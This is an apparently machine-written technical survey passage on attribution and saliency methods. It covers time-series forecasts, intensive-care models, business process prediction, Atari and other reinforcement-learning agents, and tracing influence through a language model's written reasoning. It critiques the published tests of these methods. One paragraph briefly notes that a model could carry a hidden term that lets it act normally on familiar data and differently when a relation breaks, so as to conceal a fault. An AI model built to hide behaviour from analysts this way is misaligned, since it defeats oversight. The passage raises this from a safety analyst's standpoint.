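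Suppose β is 1, γ and δ are both 0.5, and a customer had €800 in January and €400 in February. Then f₁ and f₃ forecast €400, and f₂ forecasts €800. If someone changes only the January entry, to €1,000, f₁ still forecasts €400, but f₂ rises to €900 and f₃ falls to €350.

A method can confuse the two models if it measures only how much knowing the January figure shifts the expected forecast. An extra €100 in January means an extra €50 in February on average, so the expected forecast of f₁ rises by €50 even though f₁ never uses the January figure. The shift per euro is βδ for f₁ and βδ + γ for f₂. If γ equals −2βδ, the two shifts have the same size, and no threshold on that size can separate f₂, which uses the January figure, from f₁, which does not.

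The preprint's first set of results covers methods that hide parts of the input. TimeSHAP and ShapTime adapt SHAP to sequences, and TS-MULE applies LIME to stretches of a series. The scores are those for x₁:

| Method | f₁ (correct: 0) | f₂ (correct: above 0) | f₃ (0, according to the preprint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
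| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The second set covers gradient methods:

| Method | f₁ (correct: 0) | f₂ (correct: above 0) | f₃ (0, according to the preprint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temporal Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Six of the eight methods correctly give x₁ a score of 0 under f₁, so these results only weakly support the claim that attribution methods in general treat mediated influence as direct influence. Only ShapTime clearly does this. The preprint also gives a proof that every version of SHAP gives x₁ a nonzero score under f₁, but its own result for Kernel SHAP contradicts this. The proof applies to the version that fills in hidden values from correlated ones. The usual version changes the January value independently of the February value, which does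 not change the output of f₁.

### Whether a hidden dependence should count

All eight methods fail on f₃ by the preprint's standard, which requires that two models receive the same scores if they agree on all real data. This standard is sensible because a bank explaining its forecasts for actual customers has little use for scores that depend on customers who could not exist.

But f₃ does depend on x₁, as the fall from €400 to €350 shows. The bracketed term measures how far the February balance departs from what January's would predict, and it is zero only while the usual relation holds. A data-entry error or a change in how customers spend would break that relation. Someone could also use such a term to hide a fault in a model, so that it behaves normally on familiar data and differently when the relation breaks. A safety analyst would want to know about this dependence but could not learn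 of it from a score of 0.

The standard cannot distinguish some models that use different inputs. When x₂ is exactly δx₁, a model that computes βδx₁ agrees with f₁, so the two must receive the same scores, even though the first uses only the January balance and f₁ uses only February's. The same problem arose with the two credit bureaus. The preprint also requires a score of 0 for any input that adds nothing once the others are known. Without noise, each month's balance follows from the other's, so both months score 0 and f₁ appears to depend on neither.

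A nonzero score is not enough for the safety analyst either. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ 0.40 under f₂ and 0.20 under f₃, which suggests that both models use January in the same way but to different degrees. Two interventions distinguish the models. Raising January by €100 and February by the €50 that the data would predict raises f₁ and f₃ by €50 and f₂ by €100. Raising January alone by €100 leaves f₁ unchanged, raises f₂ by €50 and lowers f₃ by €25. An analyst should report both tests, because the first describes forecasts for ordinary customers and the second finds the hidden dependence on January.

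### Heatmaps in intensive care

Real time series can have thousands of steps. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) trained a network to estimate every five minutes whether a patient's circulation would fail within the next 12 hours. A seven-day stay has 2,016 time steps and 231 variables. Most methods produce a separate heatmap for each prediction, so one patient's heatmaps contain about 939 million scores for the failure class alone, and there is no established way to combine them.

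Yadav and Subbian applied 14 methods to the records of two patients and judged the maps by eye. Maps for predictions five minutes apart often looked very different, although the patient was in circulatory failure both times. Gradient and SHAP methods put most of their scores on the current time step and left earlier ones almost blank, which is little help to someone looking for early warning signs.

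Maps from occlusion and similar methods also contained scores influenced by observations made after the prediction. The researchers had blocked every connection from later observations to earlier predictions, so if the network worked as designed, replacing a later measurement should not change the prediction, and such scores cannot be faithful. The fault could be in the methods, the software or the blocking, and an analyst would need to find out which before trusting any of the maps.

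The complaint about abrupt changes is less convincing. A patient's condition may change smoothly while the network's use of the measurements changes abruptly, and a faithful map would show those abrupt changes. Yadav and Subbian recommend methods that learn a mask over the record, partly because their maps are smoother. But some of these methods penalize abrupt changes, so they would tend to produce smooth maps regardless of how the network behaved. That is a drawback for debugging, the use Yadav and Subbian have in mind.

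### FIT, WinIT and Dynamask

Three methods designed for time series try to avoid the unrealistic inputs that cause trouble with f₃.

FIT, short for Feature Importance in Time, replaces a measurement with a value that a second model generates from the rest of the record. It measures how much the predicted probabilities change using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the prediction from the full record and q is the prediction with the measurement replaced. If the estimated risk of failure drops from 80% to 50%, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19.

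WinIT extends this to a window of later predictions, so a measurement with a delayed effect still receives credit. *TimeSAE* (2026) omits FIT from its comparison on the grounds that WinIT performs better.

Dynamask learns a mask, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every variable at every time step. Where the number is low, Dynamask averages the measurement with those at nearby time steps. It searches for a mask that leaves few measurements intact while barely changing the prediction, and it penalises masks that change abruptly over time.

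FIT and WinIT give x₁ a score of 0.00 on all three forecasting models. That score is correct for f₁, correct for f₃ by the preprint's standard, and wrong for f₂. Dynamask scores 0.00, 0.01 and 0.00, which the preprint counts as correct for all three models. The preprint describes the three methods as the most promising starting point because they do not attribute influence to inputs that have none. But a method that returned 0 for every input would do as well as FIT and WinIT here. Dynamask's success also depends on a threshold of exactly zero. At a threshold of 0.02, it would miss the influence in f₂, and TS-MULE, which fails on f₁ because of a score of 0.01, would pass on f₁.

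Larger benchmarks from 2026 favour an older method. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, used four artificial datasets with planted patterns and one of heart recordings. The table shows how well each method ranked the time steps in the known pattern above the rest, where 1 is perfect. TimeX++ is their own method, which trains a network to produce the explanations:

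| Dataset | Integrated Gradients | Dynamask | WinIT | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.752 | 0.220 | 0.507 | 0.891 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.576 | 0.442 | 0.457 | 0.847 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.330 | 0.314 | 0.281 | 0.759 |
| LowVar | 0.869 | 0.139 | 0.167 | 0.947 |
| Heart recordings | 0.418 | 0.328 | 0.305 | 0.660 |

Integrated Gradients, which was not designed for time series, beat Dynamask and WinIT on all five models of intensive-care records that Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*. They replaced the measurements each method scored highest with the patient's nearest other reading of the same variable and recorded how far the prediction moved. It moved by 0.031 to 0.067 with Integrated Gradients, 0.012 to 0.034 with Dynamask, 0.020 to 0.032 with WinIT, and at most 0.007 with random scores.

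Yeo and colleagues checked whether the highlighted measurements were ones that a standard severity scale treats as alarming. On their main measure of this, WinIT beat Integrated Gradients for four of the five models. A doctor might therefore find WinIT's maps more convincing even though they identify less of what affects the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg warned about this gap between plausible and faithful explanations.

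### Tests that disagree

These rankings of saliency methods depend on how the test removes a measurement. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares each method's scores with how the model's output changes when a stretch of the series is removed. The test fills the gap with either a realistic generated stretch or a cruder replacement. The method the paper introduces, also called GRAIL, uses generated stretches to compute its scores too.

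A method tends to look faithful when the test removes evidence the way the method does. On artificial data, GRAIL's correlation with the model's reactions is 0.872 under the realistic removal rule and −0.184 under the crude one, while the correlations for Integrated Gradients are −0.288 and 0.568. Menadjiev and colleagues say that GRAIL still wins on real data under the crude rule, which its competitors use, but their results for heartbeats do not support this. GRAIL leads there with 0.828 under the realistic rule, but eight of the twelve other methods beat its 0.374 under the crude one.

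A method's evaluation results can also vary between classes. For *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), Baer, Grau and colleagues built eight artificial datasets in which each series was 150 steps of noise with one planted pattern, such as a pulse or a wave. The pattern was twice as high or twice as long in class 1 as in class 0. To evaluate gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, they checked whether the scores marked the planted pattern, and whether the prediction suffered more when they replaced high-scoring steps first than when they replaced low-scoring steps first.

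The first test favoured class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, and the second favoured class 0 in six. Within datasets and classes, the correlation between the two results ranged from −0.18 to 0.291. So an average over all cases could hide poor explanations for one group, such as refused applicants, and the choice of test could change which group's explanations seem poor.

Neither test is clearly the right one. A network can recognise a sudden rise in level from its edge alone. A faithful map would then mark only the edge and score badly against a reference that covers the whole raised stretch, as Baer and colleagues acknowledge. They tested only simple series and no methods designed for time series, such as WinIT or Dynamask, so their results do not show how large the class effect is for those methods.

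### Predicting how a business case will end

A bank's record of a loan application is a list of events, such as "submit application", "check documents" and "create offer", each with a time and often other details. Companies train models on past records to predict how an unfinished case will end. The records vary in length, but many models need a fixed set of columns. A common encoding therefore counts how often each type of event has occurred so far and summarises numeric details with figures such as the mean and maximum.

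Counting discards the order. Suppose A is a credit check, B is an offer and C is the customer's reply:

| Record | Count of A | Count of B | Count of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B-A-C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second record the bank made an offer before checking the customer's credit, which could be a serious breach of its rules. If the model receives only these counts, its input and output are identical for both records, so any attribution method must give both the same scores. Ten different activities can occur in 3,628,800 orders, all with identical counts. In practice the encoding also includes times, which may differ between the records and give some indication of the order. But a score for "count of A" still cannot show that A came too late.

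The model never received the order of the activities, so an explanation that mentioned it would be unfaithful to the model. The attribution method is therefore not at fault here, but treating its scores as an account of the business process would be a mistake.

Stevens and De Smedt (2022), in *Explainability in Process Outcome Prediction*, compared seven classifiers on thirteen event logs (collections of business process records) from hospitals, Dutch municipalities and a manufacturer. Five used the encoded records: logistic regression (which adds up weighted features), two extensions of it, and two large collections of decision trees. The other two were neural networks that read the events in sequence. Logistic regression had the best average accuracy. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the first five classifiers averaged 86.08 and the networks 81.23, although cutting long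 records short may have disadvantaged the networks.

Five of the logs record applications for building permits, where the outcome depends on the order of activities. A case follows the rule if "retrieve missing data" comes at some point after "send confirmation receipt". Logistic regression scored between 93 and 96 on these logs without access to that order. It may have relied on whether "retrieve missing data" was present at all, or on other details that tend to occur when the rule is broken, so its high accuracy is not evidence that it learned the rule.

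To test faithfulness, Stevens and De Smedt ranked features by how much the model's error grew when each feature's values were replaced with random alternatives, then correlated this ranking with the explanation's ranking. The explanations were SHAP values for the two tree models and attention weights for the two neural networks, one of which was an LSTM. SHAP did better than the LSTM's attention weights in nine of the thirteen logs for one tree model and in ten for the other. On the first permit log, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.34 for SHAP, 0.40 for the LSTM's attention weights and −0.07 for the other network's.

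These numbers are hard to interpret as measures of faithfulness, because logistic regression's own coefficients scored only 0.47 on the same log. The coefficients and a constant are the entire model, so no explanation could match it more closely. They score low because a coefficient measures the effect of one unit of a feature, while the test measures how much the error grows when the feature's values change at random. SHAP's correlation of 0.45 is therefore weak evidence against it. Stevens and De Smedt also note that their measures ignore the information lost in the encoding, so an explanation could score perfectly even if the encoding had discarded the order of events entirely.

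### Scores for segments of a record

Models that process events in sequence can use their order, but a separate score for each of 30 events is hard to read. *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* therefore divides each record into segments and computes one SHAP value per segment. To find the boundaries, it first estimates how often each activity directly follows each of the others. A step with probability T adds a penalty of −log T if it stays inside a segment, and every boundary adds a fixed penalty. The algorithm looks for the division with the lowest total penalty.

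A common step with a probability of 0.9 has a negative log-probability of 0.11, and a rare one with a probability of 0.02 has a value of 3.91. With a penalty of 2, the algorithm keeps the first step in its segment and cuts at the second. Because these values are added together, it cuts wherever a step is rarer than a threshold set by the penalty. The boundaries therefore depend on the event log, not on the model being explained.

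The study trained LSTM networks on the first 30 events of loan and permit cases. To test the scores, it altered the highest-scoring 40% of each record and recorded the relative change in the prediction, which should be large. It then altered the rest, which should have little effect. The results for loans were:

| Predicted outcome | What receives a score | Change from altering the high-scoring part | Change from altering the rest |
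|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Single events | 0.909 | 0.525 |
| Accepted | Segments | 1.278 | 0.233 |
| Cancelled | Single events | 0.832 | 0.005 |
| Cancelled | Segments | 0.769 | 0.008 |

The study concludes that scores for single events are more faithful and scores for segments more readable. For loans, single-event scores are more faithful only when the network predicts cancellation. When it predicts acceptance, segments do better on both measures, though the results vary widely between cases. Segments may do better here because altering scattered events breaks up sequences the network has learned, which makes even unimportant events seem to matter. For permits, the differences are mostly small. Using segments therefore reduces faithfulness only modestly, if at all, and the effect depends on the class, as in Baer and colleagues' experiments.

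How much segments improve readability depends on the records. Loan cases divide into about six to nine segments, and when a case is cancelled, the segments where the bank creates one offer after another push the prediction towards cancellation. This is easier to grasp than 30 separate scores, although the evidence for readability comes from examples, not from tests with readers. The permit log has 283 different activities and few common sequences, so its segments average about two events and do little to simplify the explanation.

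The study suggests that repeated offers may indicate a bottleneck in the bank's process. The scores support only the narrower claim that the network associates repeated offers with cancellation. Hesitant customers may both ask for more offers and cancel more often, in which case limiting the number of offers would not prevent those cancellations.

Segment scores also don't show whether the network uses the order of events, because SHAP replaces all the events in a segment at once. A high score may reflect which activities occurred, when they occurred, or their order. To test whether the network uses the order, an analyst can swap two activities, keep the recorded times in place, and run the network again.

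## Agents that act over many steps

A policy that sets customers' credit limits affects its own later inputs, unlike a model that predicts how a loan case will end. Researchers train such policies by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as possible over many steps. Most experiments with saliency maps for these agents use Atari video games, where the input is a picture of the screen and the reward comes from the score.

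### Saliency maps for a policy

A game-playing agent computes a score for each action, much as an image classifier computes one for each class. In many agents this score is the Q-value, Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes action a in situation s. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 32 works that compute saliency maps for agents. Seven use gradients, ten alter the picture, and fifteen use attention.

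A gradient map, often called a Jacobian map in this literature, gives each pixel the score ∂Q(s, a)/∂s, just as for a classifier. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found such maps hard to interpret and blurred small areas of the screen instead. Their score for an area is

S = ½ ‖π(I₁, …, Iₜ) − π(I₁, …, I′ₜ)‖²

Here I₁ to Iₜ are the frames so far, I′ₜ is the current frame with one area blurred, and π is the list of scores for all actions. Earlier frames are unchanged.

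Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, cover a whole object, such as a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, with the background colour. They score the object as Q(s, a) − Q(s₀, a), where s₀ is the screen without the object. A positive score means the object raises the predicted reward. Other methods differ mainly in how they alter the picture. For example, one method in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) covers the picture with many random masks.

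Attention maps show the weight that an agent's attention module gives each region of the screen, so they require an agent with such a module. As in language models, the weight a region receives can differ from how much the region affects the output.

An object can score high without affecting the choice between actions. Suppose an agent facing two doors assigns a Q-value of 8 to the left door and 5 to the right. Masking a coin in the corner lowers both values by 3, so the coin scores 3, but the agent still goes left. Masking the left door's colour lowers that door's value to 6 and raises the right door's value to 7. The colour scores only 2, but masking it reverses the choice. The blur formula includes the rejected action, but with these numbers it would still rank the coin above the colour, at 9 against 4.

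### A key at step 1 and a door at step 20

Now suppose the agent sees a red or blue key at step 1, walks down a corridor, and at step 20 has to open the door of the same colour. Its memory state m is +1 after a red key and −1 after a blue one. In frame 20, p is +1 if the red door is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The agent computes y = m × p and goes left if y is positive. If blurring makes the doors indistinguishable, p becomes 0, and the blur formula applied to y gives:

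| Key at step 1 | Red door | y | Choice | Score for the doors in frame 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Left | +1 | Left | ½ |
| Blue | Left | −1 | Right | ½ |

The saliency maps for frame 20 are the same in both runs, although the agent makes opposite choices. The key caused the difference, but it is no longer on the screen.

One remedy is to treat all 20 frames as inputs and take gradients with respect to each of them, which gives the key in frame 1 a score too. Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, reduce such gradients to one number, the average distance that the policy looks back:

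ρ = Σ wₜ(T − t) / Σ wₜ

T is the number of steps, and wₜ is the average size of the gradients of all later outputs with respect to observation t. If the key is the only earlier observation that matters, and it affects only the choice at step 20, ρ is 19.

The measure is less accurate when an agent acts on its memory at every step. In one task, the agent had to repeat the observation from one step earlier. Two agents did this almost perfectly, but their measured look-backs were 8.4 and 10.6 steps. Part of the excess comes from the formula, which averages an observation's influence over all later outputs but measures its distance from the last step. For an agent that copies the previous observation at each of 50 steps, the formula gives 10.9.

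Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also ran a more direct test by rebuilding the agent's memory from only its most recent observations. The first of the two copying agents did best with only the last two observations. The agent in the corridor would need all 20 frames, because with only the last 19 it would never have seen the key.

Even this test does not show what the agent carries from step 1 to step 20. If the red door is always on the left, an agent could remember the colour, or it could remember "left" and ignore the doors. It could also do without memory by walking along the left wall after a red key and the right wall after a blue one, then taking the nearest door. In that case its earlier actions have put the information into frame 20, and a map would correctly highlight the agent's own position without showing how it got there. All three agents behave alike in ordinary runs, but two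 changes to the corridor just before step 20 separate them. After a red key, they would go:

| What carries the information | Doors swapped | Agent moved to the opposite wall |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the colour | Right | Left |
| Memory of the direction | Left | Left |
| Position in the corridor | Left | Right |

An agent might also choose a door by predicting what is behind it. A saliency map can't show the predicted scene, because that scene is not part of the current frame. Researchers have found this kind of planning in an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, but they had to examine the agent's internal values to find it.

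Memory also complicates a well-known interpretation of a saliency map. Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent that won over 95% of its games of Pong. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability with a precise series of moves, and was therefore not robust. This may be right, but the agent had a memory state and they made the map by blurring only the current frame, so the agent could also have been following the ball from earlier frames. Changing the ball's course in mid-flight would help decide between these explanations.

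### Claims about Atari agents

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers test their interpretations of saliency maps. They reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 of the papers, that used saliency maps as evidence. In all 46, the researchers took the highlighted areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. They provided further experimental evidence for only 3 of the claims.

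| Type of map | Claims | With an explanation | With further experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blur and similar | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object masking | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |

Annasamy and Sycara suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside it, but the agent walked past the pellet. They also turned a formation of enemies in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a submarine agent had not learned to surface for air, and they confirmed over repeated games that it mostly died of suffocation.

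Other claims are hard to test as written. According to one, an agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues call this unfalsifiable, which is a little harsh, since someone could put an enemy in the diver's place and check whether the agent acts the same way. But the original claim did not specify any such test. They recommend a template that makes the test easier to find:

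{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For the agent in the corridor, X could be the doors, R the colour of the key, and B opening the door that matches the key. If the claim is true, the agent will go right when someone swaps the doors after it has seen a red key. An agent that remembers the direction or relies on its position would fail this test. The template also separates what the agent does (B) from what it represents internally (R).

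### Changing the game instead of the picture

Atrey and colleagues argue that altering pixels, as saliency methods do, is the wrong kind of intervention for testing a claim about balls, enemies or tunnels. A game stores its state, including every object's position, and draws each frame from that state. Blurring the ball changes the picture but not the ball's position in the game's state, so it creates an off-distribution input, a frame the game would never draw.

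If the experimenter moves the ball in the game itself, the game draws the new situation correctly, and later frames follow from it. Atrey and colleagues did this with ToyBox, a version of several Atari games that let them set the game's state directly. But moving the player changes its distance from every enemy, so the experimenter cannot attribute the effect to one of them. Even a correctly drawn frame can also show a situation that the agent never met in training.

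They tested three claims on agents trained to play Breakout and Amidar, using gradient, blur and object-masking maps.

The claim about Breakout was that agents learn to aim at tunnels. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball hit many bricks from behind. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel. If the highlight means that the agent has learned to recognise tunnels, it should move with the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the highlight became weaker on the left and stronger on the right. The paddle was also on the right, so they tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return.

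The highlight therefore depended on the tunnel's location. This test does not settle whether the agent aims at tunnels, because it measured saliency and not where the ball went. An agent could aim at a tunnel in any position even if its action scores were more sensitive to the tunnel in some positions than in others. Counting how often the ball entered the moved tunnel would have tested the behaviour directly.

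Amidar resembles Pac-Man, and the maps of the Amidar agent often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. The claim was that the agent used the score as a guide to its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways and compared each altered game with normal play over 1,000 steps, averaging 50 runs. Correlations near 1 would mean that saliency changed most when the reward did:

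| Change to the displayed score | Correlation between change in reward and change in object saliency |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Set to a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 |
| Started at 3,000 and then counted down | 0.119 |

The agent collected different amounts of reward under the four changes, usually because it died early, while the saliency of the score stayed much the same. The map correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but it gave little indication of which changes would reduce its reward the most. Atrey and colleagues describe all but one of the correlations as statistically insignificant, but their appendix lists p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. However, those p-values are calculated as if successive steps of a game were independent, and even the largest correlation accounts for less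 than 8% of the variation, so the conclusion that the link is weak still holds.

The third claim was that the Amidar agent had learned to notice and avoid nearby enemies. In ordinary play, the blur maps gave all five enemies somewhat higher scores when they were closer, with correlations between distance and score of −0.19 to −0.32. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies towards or away from the player, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, so something other than distance probably produced the pattern in ordinary play. With object masking, the relation was inconsistent even in ordinary play, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their scores. This is good evidence against using an enemy's saliency as a measure of how close the agent takes it to be. The test did not record whether the agent changed direction, so it may still have avoided enemies.

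The researchers studied two games and one type of agent, a network without a memory state, trained with a single algorithm. They chose the claims by watching for unusual, interesting or popular behaviour, so three failures do not show how often such claims fail in general. They also warn that repeated interventions would not work well on agents with memory, because such an agent's reaction to one change may depend on earlier changes. They recommend using saliency maps for exploration and testing any explanation separately. The best results of Greydanus and colleagues fit this advice. They noticed that their Ms. Pac-Man agents were not tracking the ghosts, checked the rewards, and found no penalty for being caught.

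### Recent practice

Saliency maps remain popular, but researchers still rarely compare or evaluate explanations of agents. Saulières counts 238 papers directly about explaining agents, up to 2024. Only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method, and 55 include a user study. Unlike classifiers, agents take sequences of actions, but most of the work explains whole policies or single actions, and only 13 works explain sequences.

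Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, come much closer to what Atrey and colleagues asked for. They add up the saliency scores of all pixels in an object, such as the ball or the bricks, average the results over 50 fixed frames, and repeat this throughout training. They define the agent's attention to an object as that object's share of the total saliency. Because the frames stay the same, changes in these shares must come from changes in the network.

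Researchers compared agents trained with four algorithms to play Breakout. At first, all the agents' saliency shifted from the bricks to the ball and paddle. Later, the DQN and QR-DQN agents had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, while the other two groups had about 20%. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, and the others played about as well as before. Recolouring the wall or the score display had no measurable effect on any group. The test shows that the DQN and QR-DQN agents depended on the bricks' appearance. Here the saliency scores corresponded to a difference in behaviour that the game scores had not revealed.

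In a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward, the agents' saliency maps still showed some saliency on that ball. Beylier and colleagues gave trained agents 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both, and the agents did sometimes go for the unrewarded one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change the agents' preferences, so they were not simply choosing by colour.

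Their third interpretation has weaker support. A simulated arm had to press the button whose colour matched a display, and the saliency was mostly on signals about the arm's position. The researchers suspected that the agent had memorised where the buttons were. They trained new agents with buttons that moved, and these agents had more saliency on the buttons. But the new agents performed badly, averaging −4.5 against 76.4, and comparing them with the original agents gives only indirect evidence about the original ones. Moving the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones would show whether it reaches for the old positions.

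*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) presents saliency maps without such a test. The agent steers one simulated aircraft from the top of a square airspace to the bottom, around a circular no-fly zone in the middle. Its network has six inputs: the aircraft's two coordinates, its distance from the target, its heading, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. The saliency scores are the gradients of the highest Q-value with respect to these inputs.

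During one flight, the scores for the zone's coordinates peaked as the aircraft passed it, and the score for the target dominated at the end. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as a shift in priorities from safety to reaching the goal, and think the final pattern reflects the agent's "confidence in its trajectory". The gradients do not justify these conclusions, because they measure how sensitive the predicted reward is to each input, and an input can raise or lower the prediction for all three possible turns equally without affecting which one the agent takes. The aircraft's position also determines its distance from the target, so changing the distance alone describes an impossible situation.

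The scores for the no-fly zone are the most doubtful. The paper places the zone at a single fixed position. If it stayed there throughout training, the network was never trained on any other coordinates, and the gradient would describe its reaction to inputs it had never received. An agent that had memorised a curve around the middle of the airspace could fly the same route and produce similar maps. An easy test would be to move the zone and fly again. If the aircraft flew through the new zone, the map would have badly misled a controller who relied on it.

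### Whether maps help people predict agents

A map that leaves out memory and plans could still help people anticipate what an agent will do. The evidence for this is thin.

Greydanus and colleagues trained a Breakout agent on frames with extra pixels that revealed an expert player's next move. A second agent received random pixels in the same place. Both played well, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching. They showed videos of the two agents to 31 students and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without saliency maps, 35.5% chose the agent trained without hints, and with maps 58.1% did. The improvement is real, but the students always saw the plain videos first, and the planted hint was a visible spot in a fixed place, the kind of cue that maps show best. The students also judged only the agents' strategies and did not predict any moves.

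Iyer and colleagues showed forty participants clips of Ms. Pac-Man that stopped just before an important move and asked them to predict the move. Before predicting, half saw object saliency maps of the last three frames and half saw ordinary screenshots. The two groups did about equally well. In another task, participants judged whether a set of maps belonged to the clip they had just watched. They were right 61% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

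In a larger study, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 people without training in AI watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Before each of 14 decisions, they predicted which object the agent would attack, and then they saw its choice. Some participants were also shown saliency maps, some were shown bars that divided the agent's predicted future reward into types, some were shown both, and some neither. The researchers described the maps as similar to where the AI's eyeballs fall, which encourages people to treat saliency as focus.

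Participants' success at prediction varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved noticeably over time. When participants described at the end how the agent worked, only those who had seen both maps and bars did significantly better than those who had seen neither. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death, 10 had seen maps. Since about half of all participants had seen maps, this is weak evidence that the maps helped.

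The agent also wrongly predicted that many actions attacking enemies would bring large penalties for damaging its own side. All eight participants who noticed this had seen the reward bars. The bars displayed the predicted penalties directly, while a saliency map could show only which objects on the screen affected those penalties.

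## Language models that write out intermediate steps

When a language model writes an assessment of a loan application before its recommendation, the assessment becomes part of the model's input. Suppose the prompt contains the applicant's payment history and the bank's lending rules, and the model writes "The applicant missed three payments" and later "refuse". The payment history may have affected the recommendation only through the sentence about missed payments. Saliency scores that relate "refuse" directly to the words of the prompt can then be zero for the payment history, even if a clean history would have led to approval.

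### Tracing influence back through the text

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that the usual way of scoring a prompt discards this indirect influence. It applies a base method, such as occlusion or Integrated Gradients, to each part of the output, keeps only the scores for the prompt, and adds them up. Their own method, CAGE, also keeps the scores for the text that the model wrote. It can work on tokens, which are words or parts of words, but in their tests it works on sentences:

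1. For each sentence the model wrote, score every earlier sentence, in the prompt and in the response, with a base method.
2. Set negative scores to 0 and divide the others by their sum, so that the shares for each written sentence add up to 1.
3. Start from the answer and pass the share of each intermediate sentence on to its sources, in proportion to their own shares, until all the credit lies on the prompt.

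Call the payment history P1, the lending rules P2 and the sentence about missed payments M. Suppose the answer draws 0.8 from M and 0.2 from P2, while M draws 0.9 from P1 and 0.1 from P2. Tracing M's share back gives

P1: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

P2: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

Direct scoring gives P1 a score of 0 and P2 a score of 0.2. For a long response, let A be the matrix of shares, with one row per sentence and only zeros in the rows for the prompt. The sum A + A² + A³ + … adds up the contributions along routes of every length and equals A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. The terms eventually become zero because a sentence can depend only on earlier ones.

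Multiplying shares assumes that the part of M the answer uses draws on the prompt in the same proportions as M as a whole. Suppose M also mentioned the bank's limit of €5,000, which comes from P2, and a later sentence repeated only that limit. CAGE would still assign 90% of the credit it traces through M to the payment history. Dividing by the sum also hides how much the prompt mattered. Raw scores of 9 and 1 become 0.9 and 0.1, but so do 0.09 and 0.01, so CAGE still passes on all the credit from a sentence that the model would have written almost regardless of the prompt.

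Setting negative scores to 0 removes evidence against an output, such as a line in the prompt that favored approval when the output is a rejection. Walker and Ewetz accept that negative scores can be informative, but argue that passing them along makes the results unstable. They describe CAGE as a way of following influence "rather than a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation".

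*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the negative scores. It holds the whole response fixed, masks part of the prompt, and measures how much less probable the response becomes. It then divides this difference among the masked tokens, so the scores add up to the difference and a token can count for or against the response.

### What the deletion tests measure

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five base methods on small Llama and Qwen models. In one test, they inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of maths problems and checked whether each relevant sentence received a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE did better than direct scoring in 17 of 20 comparisons. In one comparison, which used sentence-by-sentence occlusion as the base method, CAGE raised the proportion of relevant sentences with such a share from 0.191 to 0.442. The test is closer to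 one of plausibility than of faithfulness, because it assumes that a model uses all the relevant sentences about equally.

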